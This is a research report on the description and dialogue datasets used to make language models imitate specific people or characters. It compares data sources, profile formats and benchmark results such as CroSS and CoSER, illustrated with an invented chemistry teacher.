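# Description and Dialogue Datasets for Making Language Models Imitate a Specific Individual

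## What are description data and dialogue data?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies train these models further into chat assistants with a general, helpful manner. The models can also imitate a particular person, such as a detective from a novel, a living politician, or a private person who has handed over ten years of messages. Game studios and companion apps use these imitations as characters. Social scientists use them as stand-ins for survey respondents, and a few researchers have built imitations of themselves. The target is the person, real or fictional, whom the model is meant to imitate. A model set up to answer as one real person would is often called a digital twin.

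To imitate a specific person, a model needs data on that person, which comes in two main kinds. Description data is text about the target, usually in the third person, that covers their identity, history, relationships, traits and manner of speech. Dialogue data shows the target talking with others. It can be a record, such as a film script, an interview or a message archive, or an invented exchange with lines written for the target. One kind may be plentiful for a given target and the other missing. For example, most people have no published biography, but almost anyone with a phone has years of conversations stored on it.

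### One person, as opposed to a type

Imitating an individual differs from imitating a kind of person, though the descriptions used for each can look alike. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a study of simulated computer users, contains a prompt that lists only sex, age, education and income. In a second version, a model expands this list into a biography of 120 to 150 words that includes a name, hobbies and a most memorable experience. The model bases every added detail on its general picture of people with that education and income, so there is no real person to check the biography against.

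*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024), a survey of research on role-playing models, distinguishes three types of persona. A demographic persona represents a group, and a line such as "You are a mathematician" is enough to invoke it. A character persona represents a well-known individual, such as Socrates or Hermione Granger, who is documented in biographies, novels or films. An individualised persona is built from one user's own profile, conversations and behaviour.

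That last category covers two aims, since a system may adapt to its user or speak as its user. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the first aim personalization and uses role-playing for cases where the model itself takes on a persona. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalized agents, which are tools customised for a user, from personal agents, which replicate the user. In this report, imitation means replicating the person.

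The difficulties depend on the type of persona. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *AI YOU Town* that a model playing a demographic group tends towards caricature, giving answers more uniform than the group's own. A model playing a character may behave plausibly but contradict the source. They add that a real individual keeps changing, which a portrait with fixed traits misses.

Simulating a group accurately is also weak evidence that a model can simulate its individual members. The earliest simulations of survey respondents, which Dahiya (2026) reviews in *Mind the Gaps*, aimed only to reproduce the distribution of opinions in a population. Suppose that 60 of 100 teachers favour daily homework. A model that assigns 60 favourable answers at random among the teachers' 100 digital twins gets the total right, but on average it matches only 52 of the teachers (36 who are in favour and 16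 who are against). A model that answers "in favour" for everyone matches 60 teachers but represents none of the 40 who are against. Dahiya reports that in models trained on real survey responses, too, a better fit to the population can lower accuracy on individual answers.

### A schoolteacher, described and overheard

Take an invented schoolteacher, Joan Pettifer. A description of her might run to five lines:

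- Joan Pettifer, 57, has taught chemistry at a secondary school in Hull for 29 years.
- She grew up in Grimsby, a trawlerman's daughter, and was the first in her family to go to university.
- She is a widow with one son, Callum, a nurse in Leeds.
- She is strict about deadlines and laboratory safety, patient with pupils who struggle, and suspicious of praise.
- She speaks plainly and has a dry sense of humour.

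The dialogue comes from her classroom on a Thursday afternoon and has six turns, three for each speaker. A boy called Kieran asks if he can hand in his titration write-up on Monday. She says, "You can hand it in whenever you like. I'm marking them tomorrow." He says his printer has broken. She asks, "Has your hand broken?" He says no, but he doesn't get the last part anyway, the bit with the moles. She says, "Well, that's a different problem, isn't it? Sit down. Show me where it stops making sense."

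From the five-line profile, a model can answer where Joan grew up, what her son does and how long she has taught. The exchange contains none of these facts, so a model with nothing else would have to leave such questions open or make something up. The exchange does show how Joan talks. She phrases a refusal as permission, answers an excuse with a question, and uses short sentences. It also shows that her strictness gives way to patience when the boy stops making excuses and admits he is lost. The profile mentions both traits but not what makes her switch between them. Thousands of teachers are strict, dry and kind to struggling students, so a model with only the profile has to take Joan's wording from its general picture of such teachers, and it falls back on the demographic type.

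The exchange is also incomplete. It is one scene with one listener, so a reader can't tell from it how Joan talks to Callum, or whether she is usually sarcastic or was just having a bad day. More conversations would settle this, and another line of profile ("sarcastic with pupils, never with her son") would settle part of it.

Profiles used in practice are much longer than Joan's. The 211 profiles in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) follow a scheme of 28 fields under the five headings of personal attributes, personality traits, interpersonal relationships, motivations and abilities. They average about 590 words and nearly 150 separate facts. Few conversations touch on that many facts. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, Gan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who build game characters at the Chinese video company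 Kuaishou, generated training conversations of 5 to 25 turns. These might not cover every profile entry, so they deleted from each training sample the entries that no reply reflected.

Dialogue data includes the other speaker's turns, because a reaction makes sense only next to what prompted it. Without the mention of Kieran's printer, a reader can't tell why anyone would ask a child "Has your hand broken?" Wellyanto and colleagues had this problem with a real archive, their lead author's messages. Two dating apps exported only the messages he had sent. Those apps held more than a quarter of the conversations but barely one per cent of the messages.

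### Foundation and optional extra?

For well-known characters, Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of data descriptions and demonstrations. Descriptions give attributes such as identity and relationships, which the model should recall accurately on request. Some of them, such as personality traits, also shape behaviour. Demonstrations are representative samples of behaviour, and the model should learn their patterns and apply them to new situations rather than repeat them. They include stories and preferences as well as dialogue, though the survey covers only conversation at length. *The Oscars of AI Theater*, another 2024 survey by a different Chen, Wang and colleagues, makes nearly the same distinction, dividing role-playing datasets into "role-related information" and "interactions".

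The first survey also ranks the two. Descriptions provide the foundation, and demonstrations, "though not mandatory", are crucial for vividness and fidelity (how closely the imitation matches the target). This presumably means that a model can play a part from a description alone, but less well.

The support for this ranking is thin. At that point the survey cites only *INCHARACTER* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study that shares some of its authors. The researchers had GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, play 32 popular characters and answer open questions from personality tests. They then compared the resulting trait scores with the judgements of people who knew the characters. On the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits, the model's scores fell on the correct side of the scale 71.3% of the time with descriptions alone, 71.3% with only "memories" (the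 character's stored experiences and dialogues), and 72.0% with both. These results give no reason to call either kind of data the foundation. Descriptions did better on a second test, the 16 Personalities, by 78.5% to 71.9%. But both tests measure personality and leave out manner of speech, where one would expect dialogue to matter most. The characters were also famous, so GPT-3.5's original training data already included many of them.

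Further experiments are therefore needed to test whether the ranking holds. They should test fictional characters, public figures, survey participants and private people separately, because a model starts with different information about each.

### Four layers of fidelity

The answer may also depend on which part of the person the model is meant to imitate. Chen and colleagues distinguish four layers, and they regard linguistic style and knowledge as superficial and personality and thinking as deeper.

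Linguistic style is the target's tone and choice of words, such as Joan's habit of refusing by seeming to agree. Developers usually supply sample dialogue to convey it. For knowledge, the imitation should get details such as Grimsby and Callum right, and it should not show knowledge the target lacks. Researchers call this second kind of failure character hallucination, as when a model playing Socrates writes working computer code.

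Personality is the stable pattern of behaviour and feeling that tests like the Big Five are meant to measure. Thinking, the last layer, concerns motives and decisions in a concrete situation, such as whether Joan would report a colleague of twenty years who had faked a safety check. Her profile describes her as strict about safety, and the exchange with Kieran shows that she is more lenient when someone is honest with her, but neither is enough to predict her decision. Researchers score the layers in different ways, from personality questionnaires to multiple-choice tests of a character's next decision, and a good score on one layer does not guarantee a good score on another.

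Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, divide fidelity differently, into what people say (opinions, memory and reasoning) and how they say it (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). They tested 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which did best on vocabulary and opinions, while memory was among their weakest areas. The strongest and weakest results don't line up with the two categories, since opinions and memory are both part of what people say.

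Wellyanto and colleagues had 30 people, in ten groups of three acquaintances, play a game in which one player had to tell a friend from an impostor by text chat alone. Most groups said afterwards that they had relied on vocabulary, typing habits such as punctuation and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability. Demographic facts and personal values rarely came up, partly because players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask test questions about shared history. Players guessed correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from chance at that sample size.

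### How the data reaches the model

Prompting puts material in the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model. That material could be Joan's five lines, her exchange with Kieran, or both. When there is too much material for the prompt, retrieval uses a search program to find the stored passages most relevant to the current question and adds only those. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen dataset, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

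Prior knowledge is whatever the original training left in the weights about the target, so it requires no new material. There is a great deal for Hermione Granger and nothing for Joan. This knowledge may matter little when the description is detailed. Jun and colleagues gave five recent models equally detailed profiles of 109 known and 102 invented characters and found no consistent advantage for the known ones, though they warn against extending the result to less detailed profiles.

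### Borderline cases

Survey answers are hard to classify, and much of the research on digital twins relies on them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a widely used dataset in which 2,058 Americans each answered 500 questions. Of these questions, 279 come from personality tests, and their answers work much like lines in a profile. Others record choices, including 48 questions from behavioural-economics experiments and 40 on pricing, and their answers are closer to demonstrations. Almost none of the data preserves the respondents' own wording, so this report treats survey answers as description data. Using one real person's answers does not ensure that a twin will be specific to that person. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given the full set of answers were only slightly more accurate than twins given demographic facts alone.

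An autobiography is a description in the target's own prose. It conveys facts and a written style but contains no conversation. In the Wellyanto study, the lead author wrote a 2,400-word autobiography in an hour. He also wrote a summary of his writing habits and took a 120-question personality test. Together, these three took up about 4,300 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in the finished prompt, compared with about 25,000 for passages retrieved from his messages. Interviews are dialogue in form but largely self-description in content.

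Some profiles contain sample lines. The Kuaishou template has separate fields for speaking style and example dialogue, and the profile scheme in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) includes catchphrases under speaking style. It is best to classify each passage separately, whatever file it is in. "Speaks plainly" is description, and "Has your hand broken?" is dialogue even when it appears in a profile. An experiment that uses a profile with a dozen quoted lines therefore can't show what description does alone.

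## Where do descriptions come from, and what do they leave out?

Researchers usually make a description by fitting existing text to a template. The text's writer had other readers in mind, rather than a model that would act from it, so that writer's purpose determines much of what the model can learn about the target.

### Six sources

An encyclopedia is the most convenient source for anyone famous. Volunteers write Wikipedia for the general reader, and its rules require them to rely on published sources, so an article covers birth, career, works and public events well but has little on how the person talks or behaves in private. A language model or a human annotator then extracts the fields the profile needs, such as name, affiliations and background. This works on a large scale. DITTO's 4,002 characters come from encyclopedias, and it has the most characters of the established-character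 datasets that Chen and colleagues tabulate.

Fan wikis cover fewer people in more detail. Fans write them for other fans, mostly on a site called Fandom, and focus on personality, relationships and special abilities. *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (Peng and Shang, 2025) collected Fandom profiles of 83 characters from six series. Main characters' profiles averaged between about 680 and 1,580 words, depending on the series. Minor characters' profiles were shorter. In *JoJo's Bizarre Adventure*, they averaged 489 words, compared with 925 for main characters. Jun and colleagues also used Fandom for their 109 known characters, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense each page into their 28 fields.

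SuperSummary is a study-guide website where literature experts summarise novels chapter by chapter and analyse the characters. The guides are meant to help readers understand the book, so the analyses concentrate on what a character does and why it matters to the story. In *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) turned such guides into data on 1,001 people from novels and biographies. They used the character analysis as the profile and had GPT-3.5 condense the chapter summaries into a separate life history.

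If nobody has written about a character, a language model can write the profile from the novel. Researchers choose the profile's fields, but the model selects which details from the novel's several hundred pages to include.

Questionnaires fill a different gap. In their survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) argue that biographies and collected dialogue often miss a character's motives, ways of thinking and preferences. PsyMem, one of the systems they describe, adds 26 numerical indicators covering traits, values, and habits such as how the character handles conflict. A living person can answer the questions themselves, as people do when researchers build digital twins of them. Somebody else has to answer for a fictional character, so the answers are one more interpretation of that character. Psychologists also design questionnaires to compare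 people, so every target gets the same questions, which may miss whatever makes one person unusual.

Only an autobiography is written by someone who knows the target's private reasons. It is also quick to write, as the Wellyanto study showed. But people choose how to present themselves, and they rarely notice their own habits of speech.

### How accurate are profiles that a model writes?

The main test is *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset, CroSS, draws on SuperSummary's guides to 126 novels and covers only the main character of each. The researchers chose novels published in 2022 or 2023 so that models were less likely to have memorised them. To make a reference profile for each character, GPT-4 sorted the guide's analysis into four fields (attributes, relationships, events and personality),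 and two annotators checked that nothing essential was lost.

Models then wrote their own profiles of up to 1,200 words from the novels. Most of the books were too long for the models of the time, so the researchers cut them into pieces of 3,000 tokens. In one method, the model summarised each piece and merged the summaries. In another, it kept a running profile and revised it after every piece. For 47 shorter novels, it read the whole book at once. Llama-3-70B compared each profile with the reference and scored its factual consistency from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 profiles, its scores correlated at 0.75 with those of human annotators. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model overall, scored as follows.

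| Method | Attributes | Relationships | Events | Personality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running profile, 126 novels | 3.72 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 3.87 | 3.60 |
| Merged summaries, 126 novels | 3.81 | 3.48 | 3.36 | 4.23 | 3.72 |
| Whole book at once, 47 novels | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.72 | 4.28 | 3.95 |

Personality was the strongest field each time, probably because a broad trait is harder to get wrong than a sequence of events. Events were the weakest field in two of the three rows, by a wide margin for most of the smaller models.

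The mistakes were often serious. The novel *Trust* contains a second novel, whose hero, Benjamin Rask, is based on Andrew Bevel, a character in the outer story. The model gave Rask some of Bevel's traits. In *The Housemaid's Secret*, Millie shoots a man she believes to be Douglas and later learns that he was someone else, but the model missed this. It also described one woman as an empathetic person who longs for acceptance, while the guide describes her as manipulative and willing to commit fraud. Another profile covered a man's colleagues but omitted his sister, although the guide lists her among the most important people in his life.

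Agreement with the reference doesn't quite measure accuracy, because the reference is one guide's reading of the book, and a true detail that the guide omits gets no credit.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the profiles were useful. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 445 multiple-choice questions that asked why a character made a particular decision. GPT-4 Turbo chose the right motive out of four 57.75% of the time with a model-written profile and 63.07% with the reference profile. Two people using the reference profile averaged 72.58%. With no profile, GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.90%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Deleting the events from the model-written profile lowered accuracy to 48.54%, while deleting the personality field lowered it by less than one point. This difference may overstate the value of life history over trait words, because GPT-4 wrote the questions from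 chapter summaries of the same books, so an events field could sometimes contain the answer.

*Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later measured how descriptions affect the imitation itself. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, predicted what 45 main characters from eight popular series did next in the second half of their stories. A prediction scored 100 if it agreed with the real action, 50 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted it. The average was 55.57 with no profile, 56.91 with a profile that a model had summarised from the first half, and 58.33 with the human-written Fandom profile. The model's summary gave about half the benefit of the Fandom profile, which itself raised the score by less than three points.

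Models of late 2026 can read most novels in one pass and probably write better profiles than GPT-4 Turbo did, but both tests predate them, so neither shows how much better.

### Trait lists, narratives, guidelines and code

The same facts can be presented in several forms of profile. The shortest is a list of traits, such as "strict, dry, patient". A narrative profile uses continuous prose, which can show how one event led to another, though Jun and colleagues found that converting labelled fields into prose made little difference.

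Behavioural guidelines state what the target does. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), a study of how personality descriptions affect a model's behaviour, distinguishes directives such as "always read before talking" from descriptions of personality. The researchers avoided directives because including them would have made the behaviour under study trivial to produce. Many profiles combine several forms of description. In *Deep Persona* (2026), an expert specifies the character along set interview dimensions, and the answers fill a prompt that contains a backstory, a layered personality, and enforceable rules on tone and emotional expression.

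Peng and Shang went further and had GPT-4.1 turn each paragraph of a Fandom profile into a small program. In their notation, one of Joan Pettifer's habits might look like this:

```
if check_condition(scene, "Is a pupil making an excuse?"):
    triggered_statements.append("Joan answers with a question")
```

For every new scene, the role-playing model answers the question in the first line. If the answer is yes, the program adds the statement in the second line to the model's context. The model no longer has to work out which parts of a long profile apply.

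On the same scoring scale as the later study, and again with Llama 3.1 8B, main characters averaged 64.21 with no profile, 65.98 with the written profile and 68.38 with the code. For the main characters of *A Game of Thrones*, the written profile lowered the average from 64.93 to 61.52. Picking out only the relevant paragraphs gave 66.04, hardly better than the full profile, so most of the code's gain must come from spelling out the logic. The code worked better than plain text for calculating characters such as Littlefinger, but worse for emotionally expressive ones such as Winry in *Fullmetal Alchemist*.

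The 2026 study replaces the human-written profile with rules drawn from the story. Its program groups similar scenes, and GPT-4.1 proposes rules of the form "if A, then the character does B". A second model checks each rule against the recorded scenes. The program keeps rules that are nearly always right, drops those that are usually wrong, and adds conditions to the rest, so the rules form a tree. The best version scored 61.01, compared with 58.33 for the Fandom profiles.

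### Do guidelines beat sketches?

In their review of earlier work, Jun and colleagues report that behavioural guidelines outperform descriptive sketches. They cite *CharacterBox*, by Wang, Lian and colleagues (2024), which places models in a text-based virtual world and scores how they play their characters. The main text of the December 2024 version contains no such comparison. It ranks nine models and fine-tunes two. One fine-tuning method is called "guided", but it trains a smaller model on the recorded behaviour of stronger ones and does not concern how a profile describes a character. Jun and colleagues cite the 2025 conference version, which may differ, but without an identifiable experiment to support it, the claim should not count as evidence.

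Peng and colleagues come closer to testing it. They rewrote their tree both as a list of if-then rules and as wiki-style prose with most of the conditions removed. The list averaged 59.82 and the prose 58.40, and the list scored higher in seven of the eight series. The prose scored about the same as the fans' own profiles. This supports guidelines over sketches, but the gap is less than one and a half points, and the test used one small model playing well-known characters.

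Other evidence is indirect. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) reports that models were inconsistent when asked to turn a persona description directly into a playing strategy, and proposes a personality questionnaire as an intermediate step. *Deep Persona* expresses doubt that instructions about behaviour can keep a role consistent over a long period. It argues that behaviour has to emerge from a well-defined inner context, although its prompt also includes rules.

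### What gets lost

Suppose Joan has a colleague, Martin Oakes, who is also strict about deadlines. When Kieran asks him for more time, he says, "Friday at four, Kieran. It was Friday at four for everyone else." Joan answers the same request with, "You can hand it in whenever you like. I'm marking them tomorrow." "Strict" describes both teachers accurately, but a model given only that word would probably write something like Martin's line, because his is the more usual way of being strict.

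Another difference is that Joan stops being strict once a pupil admits to being lost, while Martin may not. Psychologists call a stable pattern of this kind a behavioural signature. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that a model can supply such patterns from a description. Two characters differed only in their persona descriptions, and the sceptical one added conditions to its advice, such as treating a careless colleague differently from a malicious one. But a model that has no scenes to learn from can only guess when a particular person would change their behaviour. A guideline can record when Joan relents, but it still won't contain her words. Often, a wiki author has paraphrased the character and a second model has paraphrased the wiki author before the description reaches the model.

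Descriptions also tend to omit how the target's manner changes with each person, since a profile usually just lists relationships. Peng and colleagues built extra rules for nine pairs of characters, using only moments when one had just responded to the other. Scores in those moments rose for all nine pairs, by 2 to 11 points. The largest gain was for Haruhi Suzumiya with her classmate Kyon, from 56.45 to 67.74.

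Most profiles also describe the person at a single point in time. Tyrion Lannister's Fandom profile centres on the Battle of the Blackwater, where he defends the capital. Peng and Shang found that it fitted him best in season 2, when the battle takes place. It needed more correction in seasons 3 and 4 than in seasons 5 to 8, after he had fled the city. Updating the profile whenever a prediction failed improved the results for *A Game of Thrones*, particularly with profiles written as code. Joan's profile has the same weakness. It records that she is a widow, but not whether she was as dry before her husband died.

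Details the writer thought unimportant are the hardest omissions to detect. Fans write at length about their favourite characters, and study guides concentrate on whatever moves the plot. A detail the first writer left out can be recovered only by going back to the novel or the person. A biographer of Joan would probably leave out her question about Kieran's hand, though a former pupil might recognise her by it.

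## Where does recorded dialogue come from, and how is it prepared?

Recorded dialogue contains the target's own words, so it keeps details such as Joan's question about Kieran's hand. For a fictional character, the novelist's or scriptwriter's lines serve as the recording. Before a model can use the raw material, somebody usually has to identify who is speaking, split the talk into exchanges, and add anything the people present could see that the transcript doesn't show.

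### Scripts, novels and games

The amount of work needed to prepare dialogue depends on the source. In the volunteer project *ChatHaruhi*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2023) collected 22,752 original exchanges for 32 characters. Some film scripts were already online, and an existing corpus had more than 6,000 question-and-answer exchanges for the Chinese comedian Yu Qian. Television took much longer. The volunteers ran speech recognition or used the subtitles, a program matched each voice to labelled samples, and people corrected the errors, often by rewatching the show. They finished only two characters this way. For novels, a language model identified who acts and speaks in each sentence, and a program then selected passages with few characters and little narration.

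The ChatHaruhi volunteers got the least dialogue from games. They took five characters from a wiki for the game *Genshin Impact*, then left them out of testing because their lines were few and disconnected. *HonkaiChat* (2025), which covers characters from another game, had a similar shortage. One of its characters was so new that hardly any text existed for her, so the team had to create dialogue. To fill its own gaps, the ChatHaruhi team had language models write another 31,974 exchanges, which make up 58% of the finished dataset. The ChatHaruhi report shows sample conversations but no scores.

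*Large Language Models Meet Harry Potter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers only Harry's conversations. Four devoted fans extracted them from the novels, giving 1,042 for training. Because models had probably memorised the novels, the researchers built the test set from passages in which someone speaks and nobody answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote replies for Harry, and annotators picked the best one and rewrote it if necessary. Many of the "correct" answers in the 149 test conversations are therefore model-written lines that fans approved, rather than lines from the novels.

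### Role-players, users and real people

Another method is to have people play the character. *CharacterGLM* (2023) crowdsourced Chinese conversations, each with a set character who has a profile. The planned release has 1,034 sessions covering 250 characters. The conversations are long, averaging about 32 turns, and sound like chat. But the speaker is a crowd worker, so the data records that worker's idea of the character.

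*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) contains 25,940 conversations that users of the companion site Character.AI had with 1,254 characters and then donated. The site's own model wrote the characters' lines, so a model trained on those lines learns to copy another model's imitation. The users' lines are useful because they show how people talk to a character. Half of the conversations had ten turns or fewer, and the longest had 11,491.

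Social media offers far more text. Gosling and Dale describe an earlier collection of hundreds of millions of turns from Reddit and film subtitles, but most of it is short, casual talk not tied to a persona. Interviews and private messages are more useful for imitating real individuals. The InterviewSim corpus contains interviews with public figures, and several studies, including Wellyanto's, use private messages.

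| Source | Example and size | Who is really speaking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television scripts | ChatHaruhi: 54,726 exchanges, 32 characters (also uses novels and a game) | Scriptwriters, and language models for 58% | The text lacks what viewers can see |
| Novels | Harry Potter dataset: 1,042 training and 149 test conversations | The novelist in training, often a language model in the test | Heavy annotation work for one character |
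| Games | *HonkaiChat*: 1,300 scenarios, 26 characters | GPT wrote the scenarios | Little connected dialogue |
| Role-play by crowd workers | *CharacterGLM*: 1,034 conversations, 250 characters | The workers | Depends on each worker's idea of the character |
| Chats with characters | PIPPA: 25,940 conversations, 1,254 characters | Real users and Character.AI's model | The character's side is synthetic |
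| Social media | Reddit and film subtitles: hundreds of millions of turns | Mostly unidentified users | Short exchanges, no account of the speaker |
| Interviews | Depends on the person | The target and an interviewer | The target is speaking in public |
| Private messages | One person's archive | The target and their correspondents | The correspondents may not have agreed |

### Why a line needs its scene

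Fine-tuning makes the recorded reply more probable after a given input. If the input leaves out the reason for the reply, the model can't learn to connect the two.

In one dialogue in the Harry Potter dataset, from the fourth book, Hermione suggests that she and Harry meet Ron for a butterbeer. Harry would normally agree because Ron is a close friend. In this chapter, though, he should be reluctant because they aren't speaking, as Ron believes Harry secretly entered a tournament. Without a description of the scene, the training data would pair nearly identical invitations with opposite answers, and the model could learn how often Harry accepts but not when he does so. Describing the scene in the prompt isn't always enough, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 still wrote Harry and Ron as good friends when given an extensive description.

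To capture such changes, the annotators recorded 13 attributes and 12 kinds of relationship for 113 characters, chapter by chapter. They rated affection from −10 to 10 and familiarity from 0 to 10. Harry's affection for Ron rises from 1 when they meet on the train to 7 by the sixth book. Draco Malfoy scores low on affection and high on familiarity, because he hates Harry and knows him well. These annotations would let a model distinguish a stranger's insult from an old enemy's.

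Few sources justify that much manual work, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, had a model supply the missing context. They combined 62 datasets into 21.4 million interactions. Where a conversation had no information about its speakers, a model described who was talking and their role, goal and style. It read only the first 60% of the turns, so the description couldn't give away the ending. The researchers then trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with and without this kind of context. Leaving it out raised perplexity by 13%, from 7.35 to 8.30, meaning the model was worse at predicting the real next words. The descriptions are guesses, so the result shows that plausible context helps even if some of it is wrong.

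### How CoSER turns a novel into training data

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, automated the whole process. They took the top 1,000 titles from a "Best Books Ever" list on the reader site Goodreads and obtained the text of 771, from *Pride and Prejudice* to *The Hunger Games*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did most of the reading, in four stages:

1. A program splits the book at its chapter headings, then merges short pieces and divides long ones. If a scene continues past the end of a piece, the program carries the unfinished part over to the next.
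2. The model extracts each scene's plot, the experiences of its main characters, and its conversations with the speakers' names. Models often make mistakes when copying long passages, so for the full text of a scene the model gives only the first and last sentences, and a program finds the rest in the book.
3. In a separate step, the model writes the setting of each conversation, including what each character wants, without revealing what happens next. The researchers added this step because the first settings were too thin. The model tended to omit facts that it had already put in the plot summary.
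4. The model matches up different names for the same person, such as "Lord Snow" and "Jon Snow", groups each character's scenes, and writes a profile from them.

Each message can contain speech, an action and a thought, and the other characters can't see the thought. In this format, Joan's last reply to Kieran might include the thought "He isn't lazy, he's lost", the action of pulling out a chair, and the words "Sit down. Show me where it stops making sense." Wang and colleagues call their dialogue authentic, which is fair for the spoken lines because they always come from the book. The actions and thoughts may come from the book too, but Claude inferred some of them from the context.

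The finished CoSER corpus has 17,966 characters, 29,798 conversations and 392,298 messages, an average of about 22 messages per character. Since main characters have many more, most of the others must have only a few. CoSER therefore suits training a model to play roles in general, but it has little dialogue for learning any one minor character's voice.

For training, each conversation becomes one sample for every character in it. The model reads the setting, the character's profile and motivation, and the other speakers' messages, and learns to produce only that character's messages. Half of the samples omit the other characters' profiles, half omit the plot summary, and half omit the inner thoughts, so that the model can work from less detailed prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 100 million tokens of this data,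 plus an equal amount of general instruction data to preserve the models' other abilities. They kept a tenth of the books out of training, along with the last tenth of each remaining book.

### What the CoSER models gained

The test uses 200 held-out conversations. A model plays every character in the scene for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then compares the result with the original and deducts points from 100 for each flaw. The average covers four qualities, including character fidelity. BLEU measures how many word sequences match the original. The last column gives scores out of 10 from three people, who together rated seven models on 60 of the conversations.

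| Model | Average | Character fidelity | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.99 | 40.22 | 4.59 | 3.60 |
| CoSER-8B | 56.45 | 46.90 | 9.40 | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.49 | 43.72 | 4.82 | not rated |
| CoSER-70B | 59.06 | 48.75 | 10.10 | 6.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.22 | 45.69 | 5.17 | 6.20 |
| GPT-4o | 59.95 | 48.95 | 5.90 | 4.97 |

Fine-tuning raised the average score by about 3.5 points and the fidelity score by 5 to 7 points at both model sizes. People preferred CoSER-70B to GPT-4o by a wide margin, but when GPT-4o was the judge, its own responses scored slightly higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's ratings are biased toward its own writing. The human ratings also have a weakness, because only one person rated each conversation.

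The larger model beat plain Llama by 3.8 points on books outside its fine-tuning data and by 3.3 points on books in it, so it probably learned how characters in novels talk more than it learned particular characters. The smaller model gained more on books it was fine-tuned on (4.4 points) than on other books (2.6 points). Even the books outside the fine-tuning data are famous, so Llama's original training data probably included many of them. In one simulated scene from *A Storm of Swords*, CoSER-70B gave Lysa Arryn one of her best-known lines, which the researchers attribute to what the model learned before fine-tuning. Some of CoSER's benefit may come from making prior knowledge easier to use, which would not help with someone like Joan.

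On LifeChoice, a set of multiple-choice questions about decisions that characters make in 388 novels, CoSER-70B scored 93.5%, compared with 86.5% for plain Llama and 76.0% for GPT-4o. Some of those novels may also be in CoSER's training set. CoSER-70B scored about the same as GPT-4o on the personality tests from INCHARACTER and the motive questions from CroSS.

The researchers also removed parts of the data to test their effect. Training without inner thoughts lowered CoSER-70B's average score from 59.06 to 56.04 and CoSER-8B's from 56.45 to 54.25. Claude inferred some of those thoughts, so part of the benefit of this "authentic" corpus comes from text that is not in the books. When the researchers left the characters' motivations out of the test prompt, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and CoSER-70B lost 1.4, while CoSER-8B gained slightly. Adding one of the character's earlier conversations to the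 prompt raised CoSER-70B from 59.06 to 62.63, but raised none of the five other models by more than 0.6 points.

In a direct comparison of real and generated dialogue, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 scenes, once with the books' dialogue and once with GPT-4o's version. The resulting models scored 55.3 and 54.7. That difference is too small to establish that authentic dialogue trains better, especially as scores in the main test often moved by half a point or more between runs. The dialogues themselves differed more, with a separate judge, DeepSeek-R1, giving the books' conversations 85.1 and GPT-4o's 76.2.

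*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on CoSER and reports 0.659 for GPT-5.4 and 0.435 for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Its scoring may differ from CoSER's, so these numbers shouldn't be compared directly with the original results. *ACTOR* (2026) argues that CoSER and similar work optimise for writing the next reply, but that models should also be able to predict the sequence of actions that makes up a character's story.

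### Users don't talk like characters

Training on novels can make a model worse at everyday talk. Zhou and colleagues found that CoSER-8B predicted lines from role-play better than Llama 3.1 8B did (perplexity 6.96 against 7.82), but predicted lines from ordinary conversation slightly worse (15.70 against 14.34).

In *CharacterCraft*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use Hermione to illustrate how dialogue in novels differs from conversations with chatbots. In the story, Harry tells her that he isn't coming back to school because he has to finish Dumbledore's work. A chatbot user is more likely to ask what her favourite spell is. Characters in a novel also speak to people who share their history and have a part in the plot, whereas the user usually has neither. To test whether this matters, the researchers rewrote 400 neutral questions in the style of the characters' novels. Six models' scores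 changed by between −9% and +4%, so testing with literary questions can misjudge how well a model will do with real users.

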